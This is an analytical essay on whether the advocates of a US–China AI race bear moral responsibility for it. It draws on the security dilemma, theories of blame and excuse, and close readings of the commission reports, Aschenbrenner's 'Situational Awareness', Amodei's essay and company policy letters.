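# Moral responsibility for promoting a US–China race in artificial intelligence

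## What would it mean to be responsible for promoting an AI race?

Since about 2017, and most loudly since 2024, American writers, company heads, think tanks and official commissions have told their government that the United States is in an artificial intelligence race with China and must win it. The contest has since intensified, and critics say the people who encouraged it share the blame. Whether they do depends partly on facts about the Chinese and American governments, and partly on what it takes to be responsible for something other people did.

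Critics make different accusations. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The paper adds that some of these actors probably believe the story and that others may be inflating the threat on purpose. These are quite different faults, if they are faults at all. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* (2026), an opinion piece on the progressive news site Common Dreams, says more bluntly that disingenuous rhetoric about China powers a breakneck and unregulated build-out.

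"Advocate" here means a person or body that publicly urged the United States to race, rather than an official who decided to race. Two of the best known are the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and in 2024 proposed a Manhattan Project-like programme for AI, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the 2024 essay series "Situational Awareness".

### A race to what?

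Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far above people as people are above frogs. AGI could take over the work of improving AI, so superintelligence might follow quickly. Some writers think the first country to build superintelligence could dominate all the others permanently, and only this belief gives the race an obvious end point.

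Race framing means presenting AI development as a contest between the United States and China that one side will win and the other lose. President Trump's statement "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is a very clear example. The framing goes further than saying that countries compete. Verity Harding, who directs a Cambridge University project on AI and geopolitics, accepts in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) that competition is inevitable. She still objects to calling it an arms race because she thinks the label encourages nationalism and leaves less room for collaboration. Critics of those who promote a race can therefore accept that the two countries are rivals.

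Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks which capabilities a country would have to lead on, by how much and for how long, to win an AI race. The answers differ because people use "race" for at least three contests.

One such race is the contest to build AGI first. American companies are plainly in it. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'?* (2026), Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, cited estimates that they would together spend a trillion dollars or more on data centres and computing the following year. Chan called China's leaders "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that they take the technology very seriously, but mainly as something to put to work. A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) goes further and says that the existing AGI race is mostly between American companies.

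Another contest is over adoption, meaning which country's AI spreads furthest through its own economy and into other countries. China is certainly trying to spread its AI, and Chan lists manufacturing, health care, drug discovery and government services among the places where it wants the technology used. David Edelman, a former White House cyber diplomat who took part in the same discussion, thinks power comes from adoption. He reports that some American firms privately admit to running Chinese models because they cost about 5% as much as American ones. This contest has no single moment of victory, and a country can lead in factory robots while it trails in software.

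A lead of a few months could matter a great deal in military and cyber use. Chan gives the example of China being first to get a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos and trying it on American defences. Edelman also worries about speed, for example that an air-defence system using AI could shoot down a plane, nobody could explain what happened, and leaders would have less time to talk before they acted.

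Keeping these contests apart matters when judging advocates, because evidence about one is weak evidence about another. For example, a Chinese plan to fill factories with robots does not show that China is racing to build superintelligence, and good advice about staying ahead in cyber defence does not automatically support a crash programme for AGI.

### The security dilemma

Much of the case against racing rests on the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. Jervis writes in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that where no authority stands above states to enforce agreements, many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make other states less safe, often without anyone intending or foreseeing it. Suppose one country builds up its forces out of fear. Its rival cannot be sure what the forces are for, and even if it were sure that the country's intentions were good,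 they could change later. So the rival arms too, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* explains that states whose goals are basically compatible can end up at war this way.

Robert Jervis's earlier article, *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma*, used the Prisoner's Dilemma to work out when rivals are more likely to cooperate. Each country chooses to race or to hold back. T is what a country gets by racing while its rival holds back, R is what each gets if both hold back, P is what each gets if both race, and S is what a country gets by holding back while its rival races. The dilemma exists when T > R > P > S. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does, so both countries end up with P, though both would prefer R. Cooperation becomes more likely when T and P are lower, when R and S are higher, and when each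 country expects the other to cooperate.

This explains fairly precisely how talk could do harm. Telling a government that the first country to superintelligence will rule the world raises its estimate of T and lowers its estimate of S. Telling it that China is already racing makes it expect less cooperation from China. Warnings that humans could lose control of superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues count among the main dangers of a race, instead lower its estimate of P. If P falls below S, it is no longer in a country's self-interest to race, even against a rival that is racing.

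AI looks like a bad case of the security dilemma, which is worst when a state cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can be used to patch them or to exploit them. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is also much harder to count than planes or missiles. They do not think China is obviously racing to superintelligence now, but warn that it may feel compelled to if the American narrative of a race takes hold, which would make the narrative self-fulfilling.

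A security dilemma can produce a race even if nobody means any harm, which partly excuses the advocates. The excuse is only partial because the term dates from 1950, and anyone advising a government on China could have known about it. The advocates' better reply is that the dilemma arises between states whose aims are compatible, and if China's leaders really want domination, American restraint would not calm them.

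### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing repair

"Responsible" has several meanings, and people arguing about the AI race switch between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* separates causal from moral responsibility with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion. The person caused the explosion, but it is doubtful that they are to blame if they had no reason to expect it. Blameworthiness means deserving criticism or resentment for what one did, and it comes in degrees.

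Responsibility can also mean an obligation to do something, such as repair harm, and a person can have this obligation without being to blame. A driver who hits a parked car through no fault of their own still ought to leave a note. Similarly, an advocate who was wrong about China for good reasons might deserve no resentment and still owe the public a correction.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) lays out two conditions that philosophers usually set for blame. One of these, the control condition, requires that the person acted with enough freedom. Most advocates easily meet it for what they said, since nobody forced them to publish, but they had far less control over what governments did next.

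The knowledge condition is harder. The encyclopedia's example is John, who presses a wall button that starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and Mary breaks an arm. To blame John, one would at first sight want him to have been aware of four things:

- what he was doing (he didn't take the button for a light switch)
- what made it wrong
- what might come of it
- that he could have done something else

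Philosophers disagree about each of these. On consequences, some require a belief about the specific kind of harm that followed, while others require only a belief that somebody might get hurt. The usual standard is whether the person could reasonably have foreseen the harm, even if they did not. An advocate would not need to have predicted a particular Chinese programme, only to have been able to foresee that a rival told it is in a race might speed up its own work.

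Ignorance does not always excuse people, either. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, most philosophers would say that he is to blame for not knowing, and therefore at least partly to blame for the broken arm. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen argue that John is to blame for his ignorance only if he knew he was doing wrong when he threw the booklet away. By that standard, very few people are blameworthy for anything they did in ignorance, and an advocate who never looked at what Chinese officials were saying, and had no qualms about not looking, is not to blame. Many philosophers think this standard excuses too many people. A babysitter who forgets about a child's allergy and serves the wrong food seems to be at fault, even though they did not think of the allergy at the time.

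### Excuse or justification

A person accused of wrongdoing can justify the act by showing that it was right, or offer an excuse, admitting that the act was wrong but denying that they are to blame for it. Bruno (2022), in *Being Fully Excused for Wrongdoing*, calls this account of excuses the standard view and illustrates it with Iggy, who sweetens a friend's coffee from a sugar jar without knowing that it contains poison. On this view, Iggy acted wrongly but is fully excused.

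Race advocates often say that China left America no choice. They mean that racing was the lesser evil, which is a justification and depends on the facts about China and about the dangers of racing. Their claim sounds like duress, a classic excuse, but nobody threatened them the way gangsters threaten the grocer in Bruno's example, who fires a good worker to avoid a beating. Bauschard, a critic of the race framing, agrees with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the United States cannot simply stop developing AI while China continues. But he finds Amodei's further claim, that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world, "more asserted than demonstrated".

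If the advocates had good evidence at the time but turn out to be mistaken, do they have a justification or only an excuse? Baron's *Justifications and excuses* discusses this question for reasonable mistakes in general, and traces part of the disagreement to whether people are judging the action or the person who did it. Those who think that duties depend on the actual facts will say that the advocates have only an excuse, meaning that they should not have given the advice but are not to blame for giving it. Those who think that duties depend on the available evidence will say that the advocates did nothing wrong.

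Bruno uses a case by the philosopher Frank Jackson that supports judging by the evidence. A doctor, Jill, is treating a patient with a skin complaint. Drug A would help a good deal. Of drugs B and C, one would cure the patient completely and the other would be lethal, but Jill can't tell which is which. Nearly everyone says she should prescribe A, although she knows that one of the others would work better. Critics of the race could say that its advocates recommended a gamble like B when a safer option like A was available, perhaps modest precautions together with talks. The advocates would answer that they had no safe option, because holding back might be lethal too.

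### What the charge has to prove

The encyclopedia's entry on moral responsibility quotes a principle from Carolina Sartorio that fits the charge well. A person who is responsible for one thing is also responsible for what it causes, if they knew or should have known that it might have that effect. For this principle to make an advocate responsible for intensifying the race through a speech or essay, four conditions must hold.

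1. The advocate promoted a race and did not only report one. The two are hard to separate in practice. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the arms-race story is a political tool as well as a description, because politicians use it to argue against regulating AI.
2. The claim lacked adequate support, or the advice was bad. Either will do: an accurate account of Chinese ambitions can still come with a reckless recommendation.
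3. The advocacy had effects. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged*, think that race talk does, since governments use it to authorise spending and restrictions, which people then cite as proof of the race. Edelman's view points the other way. He sees the race in American politics mostly as a rationalisation after the fact, and if he is right the advocates supplied an excuse for policies that had other causes. They could still deserve blame for speaking carelessly. Some philosophers, Andrew Khoury among them, hold that people are only ever blameworthy for what they willed and never for how it turned out, so that an essay nobody read could be as blameworthy as one that moved a president.
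4. The choices of other people do not cancel the advocate's share. American officials and company boards made their own decisions, and so did Beijing. Sartorio's principle has no clause that lets a speaker off because somebody else freely chose to act on the words, so an advocate who wants that exemption has to argue for it.

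## Who called for a race, and what exactly did they say?

The best-known calls for America to win the AI race came from two official commissions, a former OpenAI employee and executives at three AI companies, between 2021 and 2025. All of them mixed forecasts, warnings about what would go wrong if America did too little, and recommendations to the government. It helps to separate these, because someone can forecast well and still give bad advice. Their writers also disagreed, even about whether China had started to race.

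*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history from the AI policy publication Transformer, traces American fears of losing back to 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That same year, according to a later New Yorker report, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of public money to keep up. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned the Senate that if America restricted innovation in areas like facial recognition, it would fall behind Chinese competitors. Later advocates reused both the argument for public money and the argument against regulation.

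### 2021: a government that was not ready

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, was vice chair. As The War Zone reported in *U.S. 'Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete' With China On AI* (2021), the commission issued its 756-page final report on 1 March 2021.

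The report opens with *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, in which Schmidt and Work warned that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". They described China as a peer in many areas of AI and a leader in some applications, and they took seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. They also feared that AI tools would be weapons of first resort in future conflicts.

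Their recommendations were mostly about money, people and organisation. They wanted the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025. They asked for a new council to set technology strategy, an academy to train digital specialists for the government, perhaps $35 billion to revive American chip-making and $40 billion for AI research. They called the research money a modest down payment and expected hundreds of billions in federal spending to follow. In the full report, according to Transformer, they also called for a five-fold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment.

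Schmidt and Work never mention AGI in the letter. They use the word "race" once, to say that America should race together with its partners on projects like discovering vaccines. They describe a "competition" with China that America "must win" and should embrace. They are calling for America to win a broad contest over technology, much of it about adoption, with no obvious end point.

They were open about trying to change policy. They said they had "a duty to convince the leaders in the U.S. government", and they quoted Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know the least. So they knew they were asking for big decisions under a lot of uncertainty.

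### June 2024: Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner thought much more was at stake. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. On 4 June 2024, he released "Situational Awareness", a book-length manuscript arguing that AGI was imminent, which he expected by about 2027 (Kannegieter, *AI Timelines and National Security*, 2024).

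In the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that superintelligence would give whoever had it a decisive economic and military advantage. He began with the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed a huge Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By his figures, the coalition lost 292 people and Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He argued that superintelligence would do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. A lead of one to three years, he thought, might therefore be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq. Such a lead might even let a country find and destroy its rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

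He thought that Chinese companies were at best level with the second tier of American ones, and he did not claim that China was already racing to AGI. But he predicted that if and when the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) woke up to AGI, China could catch up by building power stations and data centres faster than America and by stealing the key algorithms, or the finished models, from poorly guarded American labs. He admitted that he did not know what the CCP intended, but recommended that America plan for an all-out Chinese effort, partly because of the party's record at home and partly because a dictator with superintelligence might never lose power.

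In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner warned that the greatest risks would come from a tight race in which each side threw caution aside for fear of the other. He thought a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety, while a two-year lead would let America "cash in" part of it, for example by pausing for six months at a critical moment or by moving much of its computing power from making AI more capable to making it controllable. Once it was clear that America would win, he wanted it to offer China non-interference in Chinese affairs and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. He dismissed the idea of a treaty before then as fanciful, because either side could gain so much by secretly breaking it.

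He described the danger of a race vividly in these passages, so he can't plead that it never occurred to him. He can also use them to argue that he was recommending the least dangerous way through a contest he thought was coming anyway.

The next chapter, *IV. The Project*, at first appears to predict a Manhattan Project for AGI rather than call for one. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, with the leading labs merging more or less voluntarily and Congress spending trillions on chips and power. He wrote that "my main claim is not normative, but descriptive".

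The rest of the chapter makes this hard to accept. He called a government project the only sane option and thought it would be better to start early than late. In support of the project, he argued at length that private labs could not keep out Chinese spies, that no company head should command something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and that start-ups under commercial pressure might neglect safety. These are reasons to start a government project, whereas a forecast would only need reasons to expect one.

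He did attach conditions. He suggested that the Senate confirm the project's key officials, since Congress and even the vice president had known nothing about the original Manhattan Project. He wanted democratic allies to take part, partly to check how America used its power. He also proposed sharing peaceful benefits with other countries, including non-democracies, if they gave up their own superintelligence projects, and hoped this would weaken the incentive for an arms race. He was not very confident that the government would run the project competently, but he believed start-ups would do worse.

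### October 2024: Amodei's entente

Four months later, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote a much more cheerful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, mostly about what AI could do for health, poverty and the economy. The fourth of its five sections is about geopolitics. In it, Amodei saw no strong reason to expect that AI would favour democracy or peace, because it would also improve propaganda and surveillance, and he called AI-powered authoritarianism "too terrible to contemplate".

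Amodei recommended an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and the equipment for making them. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority, which he called the stick, and would offer countries that supported it a share in the benefits of AI, which he called the carrot. As more countries joined, the holdouts would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition than fighting a superior foe. Amodei hoped this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

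Amodei hedged more than Aschenbrenner did. He called the strategy "my current guess", said that it would be very difficult, and accepted that the lead might be only temporary. He also credited the strategy to a forthcoming paper from RAND, a research institute that advises the US government. The passage on the entente refers to "adversaries" and "autocracies" without naming China, though few readers in 2024 could have doubted that the chip controls were aimed mainly at China.

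Amodei and Aschenbrenner both wanted to avoid an endless arms race by winning quickly and then offering generous terms. This works only if the rival accepts that it has lost. A rival that hears about the plan early may instead try harder to catch up, which would shrink the lead that was supposed to allow time for safety work. Aschenbrenner expected China to take AI seriously once it saw what the technology could do, but in these chapters he did not discuss whether American talk of a race might make it do so sooner.

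The entente idea has lasted. Anthropic has since described a CCP lead in AI as one of the greatest threats to a good outcome. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Amodei again urged a democratic coalition and tighter chip controls in a later essay.

### November 2024: the Commission asks for a Manhattan Project

Unlike Aschenbrenner and Amodei, who were private writers, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission is an official body. Congress created it in 2000 to investigate how trade and economic ties with China affect national security. It reports every year and recommends laws, but it can't pass them or fund anything itself.

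On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission submitted its annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). Its first recommendation was that Congress set up and pay for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. No other text in this group calls for a race to AGI so directly.

The Commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts, with funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defence give items in the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority ratings in a system that makes suppliers fill important defence orders first. AI projects would then get scarce equipment before nearly everyone else.

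For the report, the Commission held six public hearings with 59 expert witnesses, received classified and unclassified briefings, travelled to Taiwan and Japan, visited three American military commands and relied on a professional staff. All 12 commissioners, from both parties, voted to approve the report. They made 32 recommendations and listed the AGI programme first among the ten they considered most important.

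These numbers are limited evidence of support for the AGI proposal. Only one of the six hearings was on current and emerging technologies. The others covered consumer products, China's military plans for keeping American forces away, the Middle East, economic strategy, and Chinese stockpiling, so most of the 59 witnesses came to talk about other subjects. The commissioners also voted on the report as a whole, so the unanimous vote shows that none of them objected to the AGI proposal enough to reject the entire report, but not how strongly each of them supported it.

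The wording is also odd. The Commission defined AGI as AI "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", then added that it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. Because the first part roughly describes AGI and the second describes superintelligence, a member of Congress could reasonably have been unsure which of the two the money was for.

The recommendation gives no date for AGI's arrival and does not include a claim that China is racing to build it. In the report's introduction, the commissioners mention AI only as one of the industries, along with aviation, batteries and robotics, in which China wants to be self-sufficient and dominant. That is evidence for a contest over industry and adoption. The recommendation also has nothing on controlling the resulting AI, on allies, or on an eventual offer to rivals, all of which Aschenbrenner had treated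 as essential.

People soon grouped the two proposals together anyway. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to protect such a programme from Chinese spying and sabotage, cites both the Commission's recommendation and Aschenbrenner's "influential manifesto" as calls for deeper government involvement. It notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for superintelligence for years before either appeared.

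### Early 2025: two companies write to the new administration

Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, used the most warlike language. Transformer recounts that the day after attending President Trump's inauguration in January 2025, he ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Axios' *Global AI fight* (2025) also mentions the advertisement, which carried a code linking to a longer letter.

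In that letter, which Scale AI published on its website, Wang wrote that the two countries were in "a new kind of technological arms race". He said that Chinese models had been more than a year behind in 2023 but no longer were, and that China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. He warned that if the United States continued on its current path, it risked falling behind and staying behind.

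The five steps Wang asked for are surprisingly ordinary given that headline. He wanted the government to spend more on computing power and data (Scale AI's own business) and less of its budget on algorithms, review regulations that affect the AI workforce, get every federal agency ready for AI by 2027, and produce the cheapest energy in the world. The fifth step, on safety, was to regulate AI by sector and use, and to have the government's standards institute develop ways of testing the most advanced models. He did not mention AGI or superintelligence. Nearly all of these steps belong to the contest over adoption, and a government could take most of them even if it had no rival.

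Wang had softened his language by April, when he told a House committee about an "emerging global race for leadership" in AI (Wang 2025, *Statement by Alexandr Wang*).

OpenAI's text is longer and much more specific. In early 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments (White House, *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House's AI Action Plan*, 2025). Lehane (2025), OpenAI's vice president for global affairs, wrote in the company's comment, dated 13 March, that American companies were approaching AGI while the CCP was "determined to overtake us by 2030". He wanted AI built on democratic principles to "prevail over" the CCP's authoritarian AI.

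China's 2017 plan set a goal of leadership in AI by 2030, which covers factories and hospitals as well as frontier research. Because the sentence about 2030 appears next to a claim about approaching AGI, readers could easily conclude that Beijing had set a deadline for AGI.

Lehane's evidence for a close contest was DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released that January. He rated it as at best on a par with several American models, but took it as a sign that America's lead "is not wide and is narrowing". He then used the rivalry to support requests in five areas:

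- Regulation: companies would share information with the federal government voluntarily, and in exchange get protection from state laws on the security of frontier models. Lehane counted 781 AI-related bills in the states that year.
- Exports: America would keep advanced chips and AI from China and help as many other countries as possible to build on American technology.
- Copyright: AI companies would keep the right to train models on copyrighted works. If Chinese developers had that data and American ones did not, he wrote, "the race for AI is effectively over".
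- Infrastructure: the government would offer tax credits, loans and faster permits, and use the Defense Production Act to put turbines and transformers for data centres ahead of other orders. The Commission's DX rating works through the same law.
- Government use: agencies would buy AI faster and pay for custom national security models.

Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in the document, with at least one in every policy proposal. Some of the requests are clearly connected to China, especially the chip controls. Others, such as relief from state laws, would have benefited OpenAI even if China had no AI industry. Lehane did connect state laws to China, arguing that states can enforce them much more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones.

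### What officials said in 2025 and 2026

The US government also described AI development as a race in its Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". Asia Times quotes its opening line: "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The plan compares this race with the space race and calls it imperative that America and its allies win.

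The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with a quotation from Trump about "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios, his AI adviser David Sacks and Marco Rubio, then acting national security adviser, signed the introduction. It ends, in a passage Chiang reproduces, with the claim that "the AI race is America's to win". In the White House's *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio called winning "non-negotiable". The Department of Energy, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, wrote on X that AI is "the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States will win, in a post quoted in Angry Planet's *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*.

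Officials had adopted the advocates' vocabulary, but often had a different goal in mind. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. Sacks described winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". This was a race to sell and spread technology, whereas Aschenbrenner had written about a race to superintelligence, in which he thought a lead of a few months might be decisive.

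The tone had not softened much by 2026. Transformer reports that after Senator Bernie Sanders called for more international cooperation on AI regulation at an event with two Chinese scientists, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". Read literally, that rules out letting even America's allies set the standard, so it has little in common with Amodei's coalition. In "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", President Trump did not specify which of the contests above he meant or how anyone would know it was over.

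### The six texts compared

| Text | Author's role | What it predicted | What it asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI commission's final report, with letter by Schmidt and Work (March 2021) | Official commission; its chair was a former head of Google | AI weapons of first resort; China might lead within a decade | Agencies ready for AI by 2025, $40 billion for research, revived chip-making |
| "Situational Awareness" by Aschenbrenner (June 2024) | Independent writer, formerly at OpenAI | AGI by about 2027; a government project by 2027 or 2028; a decisive advantage for the leader | Secure labs, a government-led project with allies, a lead large enough to spend on safety, then a deal with China |
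| *Machines of Loving Grace* by Amodei (October 2024) | Head of Anthropic | Great benefits from AI, but no natural tendency towards democracy or peace | A democratic coalition that scales quickly, blocks chips and shares benefits |
| Annual report of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (November 2024) | Official adviser to Congress | No date for AGI in the recommendation | A Manhattan Project-like programme, multiyear contracts, DX rating |
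| "AI war" advertisement and letter from Scale AI (January 2025) | Wang, head of an AI data company and defence contractor | America risks falling and staying behind | More spending on computing and data, cheap energy, agencies ready by 2027, model testing |
| Action Plan comment by Lehane (March 2025) | OpenAI's head of global affairs | AGI approaching; a narrowing American lead | Protection from state laws, copyright access, export controls, infrastructure support, government purchases |

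## When does describing a race become promoting one?

Advocates accused of promoting a race can answer that they only reported one. China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI, American companies were spending huge sums to reach AGI first, and reporting these facts did not cause them. Aschenbrenner made this defence in advance when he called his main claim about a government project descriptive. The defence has some force, because a rule against describing rivalries would also stop people from warning about them.

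Sincere people can be wrong about whether a race exists. According to a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, leading experts of two earlier generations hurried to win races that did not exist and later regretted it. They included the physicists Albert Einstein and Leo Szilard, who the article says came to see their part as the greatest mistake of their lives. Their 1939 letter to President Roosevelt shows how easily reporting and urging mix. They told him that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over, and they asked him to speed up American research.

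### How a report can make itself true

In 1948 the American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. His example was an imaginary bank. The bank is sound, but like any bank it has lent out most of its deposits, so it can't pay everybody at once. When a rumour starts that it is about to fail, each depositor does best to withdraw their money before the others do, even if they doubt the rumour. The cash runs out and the bank fails, and whoever started the rumour can then claim to have been right all along.

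In the AI version, advocates tell Washington that China is racing to AGI when this is false or nobody knows whether it is true. Washington speeds up its own work and cuts off China's supply of chips. The security dilemma then pushes Beijing into a crash programme of its own, which the advocates cite as proof. The story fits only if, as a matter of fact, China was not already racing and American officials acted on what the advocates told them.

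The bank run differs from the AI race because Millingville's depositors hear the rumour and cause the run themselves, whereas the advocates spoke mostly to Americans about what China would do. Anyone who thinks the advocates' prophecy was self-fulfilling has to explain how the belief reached Beijing.

Prophecies can also defeat themselves. If the depositors had heard that the bank would fail unless they kept their money in it, many might have done so. So it matters what a forecaster tells people to do about the forecast.

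Merton's idea does not separate describing from promoting, though. A reporter who truthfully writes that a queue has formed outside the bank will make the queue longer, while a pamphleteer who urges everyone to withdraw their savings may find no readers. To decide which of them was promoting a run, we have to ask what each was doing rather than what effect their words had.

### What people do with words

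The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin founded speech-act theory, the study of what people do by speaking. He distinguished between the meaning of the words, the act a speaker performs in saying them, and the effects on whoever hears them. "There is a bull in the field" may be a remark about the scenery, but the same sentence is a warning when said to somebody climbing over the gate. People can also use plain statements to recommend things or to commit themselves.

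Transformer quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" is that China wins global dominance and the West does not. Taken alone, this is a claim about the size of a risk, but Andreessen made it in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, as a reason for the government to leave American developers alone. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* quotes Sam Altman's forecast that China would force foreign companies to hand over user data if it took the lead. The article treats such forecasts as part of an effort to lobby American national security officials.

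The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated the difference between recording and directing with two lists. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. The two lists may be identical. But if both say butter and the man has bought margarine, the detective has to correct his list, while the shopper's mistake is in what he bought. A description of an AI race is like the detective's list, and needs correcting if China turns out not to be racing. A recommendation to race is like the shopping list, and the person who made it criticizes Congress for not following it.

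An author can't settle whether a text promotes a race by labelling it descriptive. A man who shouts that there is a bull in the field has given a warning, even if he insists that he was only describing the field. Equally, people who only describe a race don't become advocates when a hawkish senator quotes their figures.

### Calling it a matter of survival

Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver, two scholars of international relations, applied the idea of speech acts to national security. In their securitisation theory, a speaker with some authority declares a threat to the survival of something the audience values, usually the state, and calls for emergency measures. If the audience accepts this, the government can take actions that would normally be ruled out. Without that acceptance, the speaker has only attempted to securitise the issue.

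Buzan and Wæver argue that an issue becomes a matter of security when people successfully argue that it is one, and that people then tend to stop weighing pros and cons in the ordinary way. If smoke from a power station just across the border killed ten people a year, for example, hardly anyone would expect their government to bomb it. If a missile from the same country killed only five people, bombing the launch site would be a serious option. A Manhattan Project for AI with first call on the country's electrical equipment belongs in the category of security, unlike a research grant.

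Securitisation theory can't show that the advocates were wrong, because it doesn't assess whether a threat is real. It applies equally to a correct warning about Germany in the 1930s. People who say that superintelligence could kill everyone are also securitising AI, but as a threat to humanity rather than to a nation. Still, anyone who calls AI a matter of national survival and asks for emergency measures can no longer claim to be only describing the situation.

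### An early warning about the talk itself

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) treated the risks of race rhetoric separately from the risks of a race. They accepted part of the messenger's defence, writing that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of talented researchers and China announcing its ambitions. But they thought both the rhetoric and an actual race could be dangerous, for example by encouraging developers to cut corners on safety or by making conflict more likely, and they looked for other ways to frame the technology that would encourage collaboration.

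Separating race talk from an actual race matters for blame, because the talk could do harm even if no race followed. In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) suggests that people who think they are in a fierce competition come to see ethical considerations as impediments and drop them. He therefore expects an AI race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", to reduce precautions and cooperation. Neither he nor Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh measured this effect, so it is only a plausible mechanism.

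The date of the warning is awkward for the advocates because the idea that race talk is itself risky was certainly available to them, even if they never read the paper. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh finished it in November 2017 and shared a best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics in 2018, three years before Schmidt and Work's letter and six before Aschenbrenner's essay.

### The quarrel over "Situational Awareness"

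One critic, replying to Aschenbrenner in July 2024, called his essay performative, meaning that it helps create the dangerous world it claims to describe. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three referred to an "existential race" with China and only one clearly referred to the danger AGI poses to humanity.

Word counts are weak evidence, since an essay about geopolitics will mention national security a lot. The critic's point about money is better. Aschenbrenner forecast that the government would spend vast sums on AGI, and the critic replied that this was unlikely unless people first came to see AGI as a matter of national survival. Aschenbrenner argues in the essay that they should see it that way, so to that extent his forecast comes true only if his argument persuades them.

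The critic also relied on a 2023 doctoral thesis by Nathan Sears, who studied ten attempts to get governments to treat something, such as nuclear weapons, the ozone hole or climate change, as a threat to all of humanity. Sears found that the attempts failed when the great powers could not agree that humanity was in danger and worried about their own national survival instead. In the 1940s, for example, hopes for international control of atomic energy gave way to an arms race. The critic concluded that Aschenbrenner had picked the framing with the worse record. The critic also doubted that America would ever "cash in" a lead to make AI safer, because officials who believe that survival depends on being ahead will find it hard to slow down.

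Readers disagreed about how much of this is right. One shared many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts but thought the essay's talk of inevitability, and of a small circle who understood what was coming, made it read as though he had written it to make its own story come true. Another replied that both are factual claims, and that there is nothing wrong with making them if they are true. A third accepted that Aschenbrenner had not properly considered the alternatives, but still thought he was more likely than not to be right about what to do.

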